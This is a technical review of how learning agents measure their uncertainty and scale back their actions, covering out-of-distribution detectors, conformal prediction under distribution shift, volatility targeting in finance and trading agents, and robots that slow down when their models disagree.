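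An agent that learns offline, from a fixed dataset, depends heavily on these signals because it cannot try an unfamiliar action and discover that it is bad. *DARL* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) compared several signals in a simple test where the dataset contained movements of about +1 and about −1, and almost nothing in between. Dropout gave nearly the same uncertainty everywhere. The ensemble detected unfamiliar positions but gave inaccurate estimates for unfamiliar movements. *DARL*'s own signal, based on the distance to the nearest examples, was low near both groups and high in the gap.

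They then added random noise to the recorded actions of a simulated hopping robot. Dropout barely responded at any noise level and the ensemble did not respond to small changes, while the distance signal rose at a noise scale of 0.1. To keep the search fast, they used a random network to compress each state and action to fewer than ten numbers while roughly preserving distances. Training was about 9 per cent slower than with a standard offline method. These tests favour a distance signal because they treat distance from the data as the correct measure of unfamiliarity, but they show that dropout and ensembles can miss gaps in a dataset.

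### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Mittag and colleagues tested all the main kinds of signal except dropout. They trained one agent to land a simulated spacecraft and fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights. They then tested nine kinds of fault on 20 flights each, introducing the fault 166 steps into a flight of up to 500 steps. Some faults corrupted the sensor readings, while others jammed an engine or changed how the craft moved.

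Each faulty reading was compared with a normal reading from the same point in a flight, because some signals rise towards the end of any flight. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, scored 0.901 without this matching and 0.539 with it. The table gives the other seven detectors' average scores over the nine faults.

| Signal | AUROC | Normal steps flagged when catching 95% of faulty steps | Steps until the detector's own alarm (334 = never) |
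|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (PEDM) | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM ranked faulty steps best but raised the alarm very late, because the designers had set its alarm threshold at the highest error on normal flights reserved for calibration. An agent that adjusts its actions continuously could use the signal before the alarm. But even with the best signals, an agent sensitive enough to react to 95 per cent of faulty steps would also hold back on more than a third of normal ones (middle column).

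The averages combine very different scores for different faults. Sensor noise was almost perfectly detectable, with a best score of 0.999. When the craft's movements changed only while the main engine was firing, the best score was 0.636, and the detector that achieved it never raised its alarm. Scores also depended on the size of the change. PEDM scored 0.927 when each movement was 2.2 times its normal size, but only 0.608 when it was 1.15 times. The paper presents these results as a demonstration in one environment, so the order of the detectors may not hold elsewhere.

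*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) also found that statistics of recent sensor readings work well. An earlier detector computed 794 features for each sensor over a short window of time. DEEDEE computes two, the average reading and how closely the latest reading resembles the earlier ones. It needed about 600 times less computation and was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives. Many faults evidently leave a simple trace in the sensor readings. But DEEDEE ignores the agent's actions, and the landing test suggests that this makes it worse at detecting faults that appear only during one kind of action.

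Ensembles still do well on some other tasks. In *probly* (2026), they clearly beat a single network at detecting images very different from the training set. Evidential networks, which learn to output their own model uncertainty in a single pass, were among the worst, although Charpentier and colleagues had rated them above ensembles for this purpose on theoretical grounds.

*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) trained models of turbulent flow on one half of a range of inputs and tested them on the other half. The largest errors were not at the points furthest from the training data. The uncertainty estimates from an ensemble of neural networks matched this pattern better than those from the other neural-network methods, which grew with distance, but the ensemble was overconfident at the border of the training data. An agent that drifts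 gradually into new conditions crosses that border first, when an early warning would be most useful.

### Why networks can be confident far from their data

A network that chooses between options usually turns a score for each option into a probability. The highest probability is easy to use as a measure of confidence, but it can fail completely. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.

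Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and its scores change linearly within each one. Scaling an input up moves it in a straight line away from the origin. Past some point it stays in a single region, so each score grows or falls at a constant rate. Unless the rates are identical, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit, so the probability of the leading option approaches 1.

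With two options, such as "brake" and "continue", the probability of the leading one is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the gap between the scores. A gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, a gap of 5 gives 99.3 per cent, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 per cent. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only means that the input has to be further from the training data before the probability reaches the same level.

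The theorem does not apply to radial basis function networks, whose output depends on the distance to stored training examples. Far from the data, these networks give every option about the same probability. Hein and colleagues trained ReLU networks to give low confidence on images of noise, which also lowered the networks' confidence on unrelated photographs. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel brightness has a maximum.

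By contrast, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that, across eight image and text datasets, networks' outputs moved closer to a constant as inputs differed more from the training data. This constant was roughly the best answer a network could give without using the input. For a network that sorts images into ten equally common classes, that answer is a probability of 10 per cent for each class.

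Each layer of the network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. The weights respond strongly to patterns that were common in training. An unfamiliar input contains less of these patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants largely determine the output. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the constants alone produced something close to the best single answer to give regardless of the input. The researchers also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network.

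The theorem and the experiments concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. A broken wheel sensor that reports a hundred times the normal speed is close to the case in the theorem, while a photograph of an unfamiliar room is closer to the inputs in the experiments.

Drifting towards a constant output on unfamiliar inputs is safe only if that constant is a cautious action. Kang and colleagues arranged this by training networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always giving the same label earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant answer is to decline. A robot that learns to copy recorded speeds lacks this protection. If it drove at 1.5 metres per second in nine-tenths of its training data and at 0.5 in the rest, the constant that minimises its squared error is 1.4. In an unfamiliar corridor, its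 predicted speed may therefore drift towards nearly full speed. An ensemble might not reveal the problem, because all its members could drift towards 1.4 together.

### Error bounds from held-out data

Conformal prediction directly gives the size of the likely error, which none of these signals does, by using data that the designers held back from training. Suppose they record the model's error on 99 held-out stops, and the 90th smallest error is 3 centimetres. The robot then adds 3 centimetres either side of every prediction, so a prediction of 19 centimetres becomes a range from 16 to 22 centimetres.

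If the next stop comes from the same conditions as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, which puts it within the range. The argument requires only that the data be exchangeable. It works even for a bad model, because the ranges become wide. The 90 per cent is an average over all stops, so the range may be too narrow for some kinds of stop and too wide for others.

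To make the range respond to the input, designers can divide each held-out error by the ensemble's spread before sorting. If the 90th smallest ratio is 4, the range extends 4 times the spread on either side of the prediction. On the dry floor, this gives 19 ± 2.5 centimetres. On the shining wet floor, the range widens to 33 ± 51, which includes the true distance of 57. At 3 metres per second, the range is only 57 ± 2.5 because the models agree, and the true distance of 76 is far outside it.

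The last two ranges are not guaranteed, because the held-out stops included no wet floors or high speeds. After a shift, the new error is no longer equally likely to have any rank among the held-out errors. It may be larger than all 99 of them every time, in which case the share of ranges that contain the true value falls from the guaranteed 90 per cent to zero.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, restore part of the guarantee by learning from misses. Their method replaces the fixed miss rate α, here 0.1, with a working value αₜ that changes after every prediction:

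αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A lower αₜ means a wider range. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001, so nine successes cancel one miss. Over a long run, the miss rate has to settle near one in ten, however the world changes.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that this guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the whole stream of predictions. It does not protect the first decisions after a shift. If every stop on the wet floor falls outside the range and the held-out errors stay the same, αₜ reaches 0.01 after ten misses, and the range then extends only to the largest held-out error. Only after the eleventh miss does the range become infinitely wide, which gives the robot a reason to stop. With γ = 0.05,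 the range becomes infinitely wide after three misses, but it also swings widely in normal conditions. A follow-up by the same authors, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), lets the speed of adjustment vary over time. The method can still react only to errors that have already happened, so it is better suited to a robot that can test its brakes gently than to one whose first miss is a collision.

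## Volatility scaling in finance

Realised volatility is far cruder than these signals, but traders can compute it from prices alone and test it on almost a century of daily data. The usual measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the interest on cash, divided by the volatility of that return. The rule that turns volatility into an action size is short:

position = target volatility / estimated volatility

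A fund with a volatility target of 10 per cent a year puts half its capital into shares when it estimates their volatility at 20 per cent, and all of it when the estimate is 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, the formula gives twice the capital, so the fund would have to borrow. Many versions cap the position, often at one or two times capital.

The estimate comes from recent returns. Hoyle and Shephard (2018), in *Volatility scaling's impact on the Sharpe ratio*, update it every day with

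σ²ₜ = 0.94 σ²ₜ₋₁ + 0.06 r²ₜ₋₁

where σ²ₜ is the estimated variance for day t and rₜ₋₁ is the previous day's return. Suppose the estimate is 1 per cent a day, which is about 16 per cent a year, and the market then falls by 5 per cent. The new variance is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 25 = 2.44, so volatility rises to 1.56 per cent and the fund cuts its position by 36 per cent. The cut comes too late for the first fall, which hits the full position. If the market then returns to its usual swings, half of the increase in variance fades in just over two weeks, and the fund gradually buys back.

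Some traders divide by variance rather than volatility. When volatility doubles, they cut the position to a quarter instead of a half, and after the 5 per cent fall they would cut it by 59 per cent. This rule gives the mean-variance size m/(gs²) when the expected gain m is held constant. In *The Impact of Volatility Targeting*, Harvey, Hoyle and colleagues (2018) prefer to divide by volatility because it requires less trading.

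### When scaling should pay

Volatility scaling can raise the Sharpe ratio if volatility persists enough to be predictable over short horizons and if returns do not rise enough in volatile periods to compensate for the extra risk. In *Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, Moreira and Muir (2017) checked both conditions for the US stock market by sorting months into five groups by the previous month's volatility. Volatile months tended to follow volatile months, but average returns hardly differed between the groups. An investor who kept a full position after a volatile month therefore took much more risk for about the same average return.

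This seems to conflict with evidence that expected returns are high in recessions and after crashes, when volatility is also high. Moreira and Muir reconcile the two by noting that after a shock, variance rises much more than the expected return but also fades sooner. They estimate that a mean-variance investor should cut the position by about half after a typical shock and then rebuild it gradually.

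A hypothetical market shows how much the last condition matters. The market is calm half the time, with volatility of 10 per cent, and turbulent the other half, with volatility of 20 per cent. Its return above cash averages 5 per cent a year. The table gives each rule's Sharpe ratio if the trader always knows the current volatility.

| Expected return when calm / turbulent | Fixed position | Divided by volatility | Divided by variance |
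|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 3.3% / 6.7% | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 2% / 8% | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

If expected return stays the same when volatility doubles, dividing the position by volatility helps, and dividing it by variance helps more. If expected return also doubles, dividing by volatility still helps slightly. If it quadruples, as variance does, a fixed position is best.

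Hoyle and Shephard derive the general condition for dividing by volatility. The Sharpe ratio of the scaled position is approximately the original one multiplied by

γ = E(σ/σₜ) + Cov(σ/σₜ, μₜ/μ)

where σₜ and μₜ are the current volatility and expected return, and σ and μ are their long-run values. The first term is the average size of the scaled position when its overall risk equals that of a fixed position of 1. In the invented market the trader holds 1.58 when it is calm and 0.79 when it is turbulent, so the average is 1.19. This term is never below 1. The second term is negative if expected returns tend to be high when the position is small. In the bottom row of the table it is −0.24, which reduces γ to 0.95.

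The Sharpe ratio is higher exactly when γ is at least √(1 + Var(μₜ/σₜ)). With daily returns this variance is usually tiny, so in practice γ has to exceed 1.

Across 142 futures and currency markets from 1988 to 2017, Hoyle and Shephard found that the first term, which reflects the behaviour of volatility, was typically about 1.3 and differed little between kinds of market. The second term varied widely, and they warn that it is very hard to estimate because it depends on changing expected returns. The median γ was 1.08, a gain of 8 per cent, but a tenth of markets had a γ below 0.63.

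### Alpha and the US stock market

Moreira and Muir's main test divided each month's position by the previous month's realised variance. For the US market from 1926 to 2015, they compared the managed portfolio with the original by fitting a straight line to their monthly returns:

managed return = α + β × market return + error

The managed portfolio had a beta (β) of 0.61 and an alpha (α) of 4.86 per cent a year. An investor could get the same average exposure to the market by holding 61 per cent of their capital in shares and the rest in cash. Alpha is the amount by which the managed portfolio's return exceeded the return on that mixture.

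A dollar invested in 1926 grew to about $20,000 in the managed portfolio and about $4,000 in the market, a difference of roughly 2 percentage points a year. The managed portfolio sold almost all its shares in the autumn of 2008 and bought back in as volatility fell. Its largest losses came in calm periods such as the 1960s, when it held its largest positions.

Moreira and Muir multiplied every position by a constant, which they chose using data from the whole period so that the managed portfolio would be as volatile overall as the market. An investor in 1926 could not have known this constant, but it does not change the Sharpe ratio.

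The method also gave positive alphas for most of the other portfolios tested. These were mainly "factors", which buy shares with some trait and bet against shares without it. The largest alpha, 12.5 per cent, was for momentum, which buys recent winners and bets against recent losers. The factor based on company size had a slightly negative alpha.

The managed portfolio can have a positive alpha and still have a lower Sharpe ratio than the market. Because the two portfolios are equally volatile, alpha is positive whenever the managed portfolio's return above cash is more than 61 per cent of the market's. If the market earns 8 per cent above cash and the managed portfolio earns 7, the managed portfolio has the lower Sharpe ratio, but its alpha is 7 − 0.61 × 8 = 2.1 per cent. Because the two are not perfectly correlated, the right mixture of them still has a higher Sharpe ratio than the market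 alone. The 25 per cent gain in the market's Sharpe ratio that Moreira and Muir report is for the best such mixture.

### Whether investors could have earned it

Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues (2020), in *On the performance of volatility-managed portfolios*, applied the same scaling to 103 stock-trading strategies. They confirmed that alphas were usually positive, in 77 cases. But the scaled version had the higher Sharpe ratio in 53 cases and the original in 50. Only eight of the 53 improvements were statistically significant, and most of those were for strategies related to momentum.

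To earn the alpha, an investor must hold the scaled and original portfolios in the right proportions, which depend on returns over the whole period. Cederburg and colleagues therefore compared an investor who estimated the proportions from past data alone with one who could hold only the original strategy and cash. Both could take positions of up to five times their capital. The first investor did worse in 72 of the 103 cases, measured by the guaranteed return that a mean-variance investor would accept in place of the risky one. For the market as a whole, access to the scaled version lowered the Sharpe ratio from 0.46 to 0.42. Momentum and two other factors still benefited.

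They attribute this to unstable fitted lines. Alpha and beta changed so much over time that estimates from one period poorly predicted those in the next. An investor might see a large alpha in 20 years of data, move heavily into the scaled portfolio, and then find the alpha gone. This is a distribution shift in the relation between volatility and return, which a measure of volatility alone cannot detect.

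Volatility clearly persists. Cederburg and colleagues split the market's alpha of 4.63 per cent into 4.87 points from the link between past and current volatility and −0.24 from the link between past volatility and returns. The stronger objection is to treating a historical alpha as a forecast. The 53-to-50 result, however, doesn't depend on estimated proportions, and it gives little reason to expect that scaling an arbitrary stock strategy will raise its Sharpe ratio.

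Trading costs are another obstacle. According to DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal (2022), in *A Multifactor Perspective on Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, earlier work by Barroso and Detzel found that costs removed the gains for every factor except the market, where the gains appeared only when investor sentiment was high. DeMiguel and colleagues reply that investors should manage several factors together. Their portfolio gives each of nine factors the weight

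a + b/σₜ

where σₜ is the market's volatility over the past month, and a and b, which cannot be negative, differ between factors. If b is zero, the weight does not respond to volatility. The method chooses the weights after allowing for trading costs, and it cancels opposing orders, so if one factor requires selling a share that another requires buying, the investor pays only for the difference.

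From 1977 to 2020, this portfolio had a Sharpe ratio after costs about 16 per cent higher than a similar one that ignored volatility, with weights set using only past data. The cancelling of orders was essential, because without it four of the nine managed factors lost money after costs. The portfolio strongly adjusted the weights on some factors, including momentum, but kept the weight on the market fairly stable. This is good evidence for using volatility as one input to a large portfolio, but weaker evidence for using it in an agent that trades a single asset.

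### Which assets gain, and what happens to extreme returns

Harvey and colleagues tested volatility targeting on more than 60 assets, with data for US shares from 1926. For US shares, scaling raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.40 to between 0.48 and 0.51, depending on how quickly the volatility estimate reacted, but there was no gain between 1957 and 1987. Corporate credit also benefited, but for government bonds, currencies and commodities the effect on the Sharpe ratio was generally negligible.

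US government bonds did worse with volatility scaling from 1963 to 2017, entirely because of the years before 1980. Bond prices swung very little in those years, so scaling kept positions large through a long run of negative returns.

Shares and credit differ from the other assets because their volatility tends to rise when their prices fall. A fund that scales its positions by volatility therefore tends to sell them after losses and buy them after gains. This resembles a momentum strategy, which has historically been profitable. (If many funds sell together, they may also deepen the fall.) How closely scaling resembled one-month momentum explained 45 per cent of the variation between assets in Sharpe ratio improvement. Much of the improvement for shares may therefore come from an accidental bet on trends rather than better control of risk.

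Scaling had a much more consistent effect on extreme returns. For almost all the assets, it reduced losses in the worst months. It also reduced gains in the best months, because very large gains and losses both cluster in volatile periods, when the position is small. For US shares, the standard deviation of one-year volatility fell from 4.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The rule is therefore a fairly dependable way to keep risk steady, even for assets whose Sharpe ratio it doesn't improve.

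### Tests that include the 2020s

Devanathan, Tzikas and Boyd (2026), in *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios*, tested a version of volatility scaling that an ordinary investor could use. Once a month, it estimates a portfolio's volatility from the last 11 trading days and moves part of the money into cash if the estimate is above 7 per cent, and it never borrows. *Memory, Roughness, and Information Persistence in Financial Markets* (2026) divided the position in an equally weighted share portfolio by a forecast of its variance. Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, compared a learning agent with a baseline that used a capped volatility rule, estimated volatility over 60 days and changed its position every 21 days.

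| Test | Sharpe ratio, fixed → scaled | Largest fall from a peak, fixed → scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Devanathan and colleagues: 60% shares, 40% bonds, 2006–2025 | 0.56 → 0.71 | 33.7% → 16.9% |
| Devanathan and colleagues: 50% shares, 30% bonds, 20% gold, 2006–2025 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 27.1% → 15.9% |
| *Memory, Roughness, and Information Persistence in Financial Markets*: shares | 0.73 → 0.73 | 28.5% → 17.9% |
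| Duong and Huynh: large US companies, 2020–2022 | 0.34 → 0.23 | 34.1% → 28.9% |

Scaling reduced the largest fall in every test, but its effect on the Sharpe ratio ranged from a clear gain to a clear loss. The 60-day estimate may explain the loss, because it would still have included the March 2020 crash during much of the recovery.

Part of the reduction in losses comes from holding smaller positions. In the 60/40 test, scaling lowered volatility from 11.3 to 7.4 per cent and the annual return from 8.1 to 7.1 per cent. An investor could have reached the same volatility by always keeping about a third of the money in cash, which would have reduced the largest fall to roughly 23 per cent. Changing the position over time accounts for the further reduction to 16.9 per cent.

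The gain in the Sharpe ratio was also uneven. The ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.35 in the five years that included the 2008 crisis, and stayed at 0.99 in the next five. These figures include trading costs, but not taxes on the much more frequent trades. For a US investor in the highest tax bracket, the ratio over the whole period rose only from 0.41 to 0.46. The researchers also chose the 11-day window after a modest search for one that performed well, so the results may overstate the rule's benefit.

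### Trading agents with the rule built in

An agent could in principle learn to trade less in volatile markets, but designers often build this rule in. The network chooses a direction and a confidence level, and a fixed formula converts them into a position size that shrinks as volatility rises.

In *Adaptive Alpha Weighting with PPO*, Chen and Kawashima (2025) had a language model write 50 formulas for predicting share prices. An agent trained with PPO decides how much weight to give each formula, and the weighted total determines a provisional position between −1 (a full bet against the share) and 1. The system then multiplies that position by

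min(2, 15% / estimated volatility)

using the last 63 trading days for the estimate. At a volatility of 30 per cent the multiplier is 0.5, and below 7.5 per cent it stays at the cap of 2. On ten shares, the agent did not consistently earn the highest returns, but in most cases it had a better Sharpe ratio and a smaller largest fall than simpler strategies. These comparisons are between whole strategies, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the multiplier.

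*DeePM* (Wood, Roberts and Zohren, 2026) builds a similar step into an agent that trades 50 futures and currency contracts. Its network outputs a number p between −1 and 1 for each contract, and the position is p divided by the contract's estimated daily volatility. If p is 0.5 for two contracts and one is four times as volatile as the other, the agent puts a quarter as much money into the more volatile one. During training, the network's rewards reflect both this division and trading costs, so it learns to allocate risk rather than money.

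In tests from 2010 to 2025, DeePM's risk-adjusted return after costs was about twice that of traditional trend-following strategies. Those strategies used the same volatility scaling, so the advantage came from DeePM's learned values of p.

Wood and colleagues added a separate defence against changes in the market. They divided the training history into windows and gave the worst ones more influence, in proportion to e^(−S/τ), where S is the window's Sharpe ratio and τ is a constant. With τ = 1, a window with a Sharpe ratio of −1 has about seven times as much influence as one with a ratio of 1. They found that this weighting contributed more to the agent's stability than any other component. It prepares the network for bad periods like those in its training data but does not measure whether the current period is unfamiliar.

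Duong and Huynh's own agent combines a learned action with a fixed rule:

position = 0.4 × learned action + 0.6 × target

The target depends on the recent trend and on the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect. It is 1 in a calm rising market, 0.5 in a stressed rising market and −0.8 in a falling market in crisis. If the network proposes a full purchase during such a crisis, the agent's position is 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08. The average position was 0.88 when the VIX was low and 0.43 when it was high.

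This agent reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.64 in the 2020–2022 test, compared with 0.34 for holding the shares throughout. But the −0.8 target is a large bet that prices will fall, so the fixed rule does more than reduce risk. An agent trained with a different algorithm and no built-in target had a higher average Sharpe ratio over five training runs, 0.86 compared with 0.62, though it earned less. The result supports this combination of trend and volatility, but it doesn't show that a learning agent needs such a combination.

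Agents without a volatility-scaling rule may not scale their positions at all. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), language-model agents used a median leverage of 5 at every level of volatility. The share of positions that ended in forced liquidation rose from 0.7 per cent in the calmest markets to 4.3 per cent in the most volatile.

### Small swings and wrong forecasts

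Volatility scaling responds only to the size of recent price swings, so it does not test whether the agent's forecasts still hold. Suppose an agent has learned to buy an asset, but the pattern it learned has ended and the price now falls by an average of 0.1 per cent a day, with daily swings of about 0.3 per cent around that average. The estimated volatility is about 5 per cent a year. With a volatility target of 10 per cent and a leverage cap of 2, the agent takes the largest position allowed, twice its capital, and loses about 40 per cent in a year. The bond market before 1980 was a milder case of the same problem, and markets can also be calm just before a crisis.

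Volatility scaling adjusts for the noise s in the mean-variance formula but leaves out the model uncertainty t, which matters most when s is small. For the earlier trader with m = 0.05 and g = 1, including t = 0.1 would keep the position below 5 times capital, however calm the market became. A fixed cap also limits positions in calm markets, but it does not tighten when t rises.

*FineFT* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) is an agent that trades cryptocurrency futures with leverage of 5 and switches to a conservative policy when market data are unfamiliar. It has several trading policies for different market conditions, and a separate autoencoder trained on the market data from each condition. It treats recent data as unfamiliar if none of the autoencoders can reconstruct them well. *FineFT* reduced risk by more than 40 per cent compared with the next most profitable method, and tests with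 components removed showed that the autoencoders reduced its largest falls in value.

Reconstruction error rises when market data look new, but it stays low if familiar data begin to precede different price movements. To detect that kind of change, a trading agent has to compare its forecasts with the price movements that follow.

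## Robots that slow down when unsure

Volatility scaling responds to noise, but a robot can also set its speed according to its model's uncertainty. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) developed a way to do this for drones and small cars that learn from their own crashes, described in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*. These robots have to crash a few times to learn which situations lead to a crash, so the method is meant to make the early crashes happen at low speed.

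### From disagreement to speed

At each step, the robot takes a camera image and considers a fixed list of short manoeuvres, each with its own direction and speed. Several networks, with dropout left on, score the chance that a manoeuvre ends in a collision. A score of zero means an even chance, and a large negative score means that a collision is very unlikely. The planner adds a multiple k of the spread of the scores to their average, and only then converts the result to a probability:

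P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʸ), where y = average score + k × spread

It then charges for the risk in proportion to the square of the speed:

cost = task cost + w × P × speed²

The task cost measures how far the manoeuvre departs from the desired speed and direction, and w is the weight on collisions. The robot carries out the first step of the manoeuvre with the lowest total cost, then takes a new image and plans again.

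The order of the two operations matters because the conversion squeezes all large negative scores into probabilities near zero. Suppose two networks give scores of −9 and −3, so the average is −6 and the spread is 3. With k = 2, the planner adds twice the spread to the average and gets a score of 0, which converts to a probability of 50 per cent. If it converted the scores first, it would get probabilities of 0.01 and 4.7 per cent, which hide most of the disagreement, and their average plus twice their spread would be only 7 per cent.

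A simplified example shows the effect on speed. Let the average score be −2 at every speed, let k be 1 and w be 4, and let the task cost be the squared difference between the actual speed v and the desired speed v*. The cheapest speed is then

v = v* / (1 + 4P)

With no spread, P is 0.12 and the robot drives at 68 per cent of the desired speed. With a spread of 2, P is 0.5 and the speed falls to 33 per cent. A crash at the lower speed has about a quarter of the energy. (In the real system, the scores also depend on the manoeuvre, so the robot can steer away instead of slowing down.)

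If a collision cost the same at any speed, the robot in the example would drive at v* however much the networks disagreed.

### The drone and car experiments

In simulation, a drone learned to fly past a single cylinder at 0.5 metres per second, using images of 16 by 16 pixels. When k was 0, so that the planner ignored the spread, the drone came close to the desired speed but crashed at high speed during training. Larger values of k made the crashes slower but also slowed learning, and with the largest values the drone never reached the desired speed.

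Any penalty might make a drone's crashes gentler by making it fly slowly everywhere. To check this, Kahn and colleagues replaced the spread term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 worsened the drone's performance without making it safer. A constant of 100 made the drone much safer, but it performed its task badly. Raising w did not reduce crashes. This is good evidence that the drone used the spread to determine where to slow down, but they ran the comparison only in simulation.

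A real drone then learned to fly round one obstacle at 1.6 metres per second, starting from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. The pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm counted each takeover as a collision. Over five complete experiments per setting, the drone had substantially fewer collisions with k = 2 than with k = 0, especially at high speed, but its final flights were slower. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the planner may have got stuck with a poor route because it doesn't seek out better ones, or that the spread may have been too large, which would leave the robot "perpetually scared".

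The one-tenth-scale car learned to drive at 1.2 metres per second without human demonstrations, and it was allowed to hit things at full speed. With k = 1 it had 13 per cent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than with k = 0, at a similar final speed. Both versions eventually finished almost 70 per cent of their drives without a collision. There were only two runs per setting, so the 13 per cent difference could easily be luck.

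All these experiments counted crashes while a robot was learning about one place. None of them moved a trained robot to a new place, where its safety would depend on the spread rising again. Kahn and colleagues also assume that the designers know roughly how the robot responds to commands, but a wet floor changes that response.

### Pedestrians who behave in new ways

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How extended the method to moving pedestrians. Their planner minimises a weighted sum of the predicted chance of collision, the variance of that prediction and the time to the goal. They no longer multiply the variance by speed, because slowing down is not always safe, for example on a motorway. Their robot instead steers further away from whatever it is unsure about.

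Lütjens and colleagues trained the planner in simulation with one pedestrian who cooperated in avoiding collisions, then corrupted the robot's observations in four ways. The total variance of its predictions rose from 0.36 in training to 0.82 with added noise, 1.37 with the pedestrian's velocity hidden, 1.93 with a fifth of observations missing and 2.41 with the position hidden. In three of the four tests, the robot had fewer collisions than one that ignored the variance. It had about as many when observations were missing.

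The robot's uncertainty did not rise significantly, however, when it met pedestrians who did not cooperate. One explanation in the paper is that these pedestrians walk in straight lines, as cooperative ones do at a distance, so their movement does not look new. Another is that dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty. The planner also measures variance after the networks' outputs are converted to probabilities, which can hide disagreement when all the networks rate a pedestrian as harmless. The evidence therefore suggests that the robot is cautious when its sensors fail, but it does not support the paper's broader claim that the robot cautiously avoids pedestrians who behave in unseen ways.

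### Speed in large robot policies

Many recent robot policies build on large networks trained on images and text. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the towel", and outputs the robot's movements, usually several at a time in a "chunk". It normally has no speed setting. *TempoVLA* (2026) points out that a VLA inherits its speed from the human demonstrations it was trained on, so it has no mechanism for slowing down in an unfamiliar kitchen.

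Most research on changing how fast robots move aims to make them faster. *RePace* (2026) compares six such methods, and none sets speed by model uncertainty. *SAIL* (2025), for instance, slows down for movements that need precision and speeds up otherwise. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) even speeds up where a policy's possible actions vary most, on the grounds that people vary their movements when precision doesn't matter.

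*What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) describes adaptive action chunking, which uses a similar number in the opposite way. When the possible actions vary widely, the robot carries out fewer of them before it looks again. Suppose the delivery robot plans 16 steps of a tenth of a second at 1.5 metres per second. It travels 2.4 metres before looking again if it carries out all 16, but only 60 centimetres if it carries out four. Each movement is still full size, so carrying out fewer steps limits how long a mistake lasts but doesn't reduce how hard the robot hits something in the meantime. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) gets a similar signal from a single planned chunk, which is much faster than sampling many.

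The two readings conflict because a robot's actions can vary either when several actions would work or when the robot doesn't know what to do. *DemoSpeedup* avoids the problem by measuring variation only on the training demonstrations, where ignorance should be small. A robot that used the same rule in an unfamiliar scene might speed up because it didn't know what to do.

Model uncertainty can now be measured separately from noise in these policies. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses disagreement within a small ensemble, and detected failures 8 percentage points more accurately than existing methods. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) replaces the ensemble with small add-ons to a single policy, which are up to about 50 times faster to use. In *SEVI* (2026), a robot that plugs in USB connectors starts a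 recovery movement when model uncertainty is high, but not in response to noise. Its uncertainty estimate fell steadily as the researchers added training data from a spot where the robot tended to get stuck. These systems use uncertainty to detect failures, recover from them or choose new training data, but not to set the robot's speed.

Robots can adjust their stiffness as well as their speed. *Generative Action-Chunk Sampling for Adaptive Stiffness Control in Physical Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) sets the stiffness of a robot arm from samples of the policy's planned actions. A softer arm gives way more easily when a person corrects it, but follows its planned path less closely.

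### A drone that slows down by ensemble disagreement

The recent method most similar to the 2017 one is a drone policy in *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026). Five predictors forecast a compressed version of the camera's next view, and how much they disagree sets the drone's speed. The drone flies at full speed while disagreement stays within the lowest 90 per cent of values from normal flights. Above that, its speed falls linearly, but not below half. At a critical level, chosen to cause about one false alarm in 20 minutes of flight, the drone brakes and hovers. The disagreement measure rises immediately but falls slowly, so a brief drop in disagreement does not restore full speed. The drone can always turn at its normal rate, which lets it look around.

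In simulated forests, Lee's most successful policy completed 21 per cent of 180 missions and crashed in 72 per cent. Lee traced 27 crashes on separate flights, and the emergency braking was not active in the last second before any of them.

A test of the policy's inputs suggests a reason. On recorded expert flights, swapping in a different camera image changed the policy's command by a median of only 0.02 metres per second, while a different previous command changed it by 0.96, so the policy had largely learned to repeat its previous command. The five predictors predict only what the camera will see, not whether the command is sensible, so they can agree while the drone flies into a tree.

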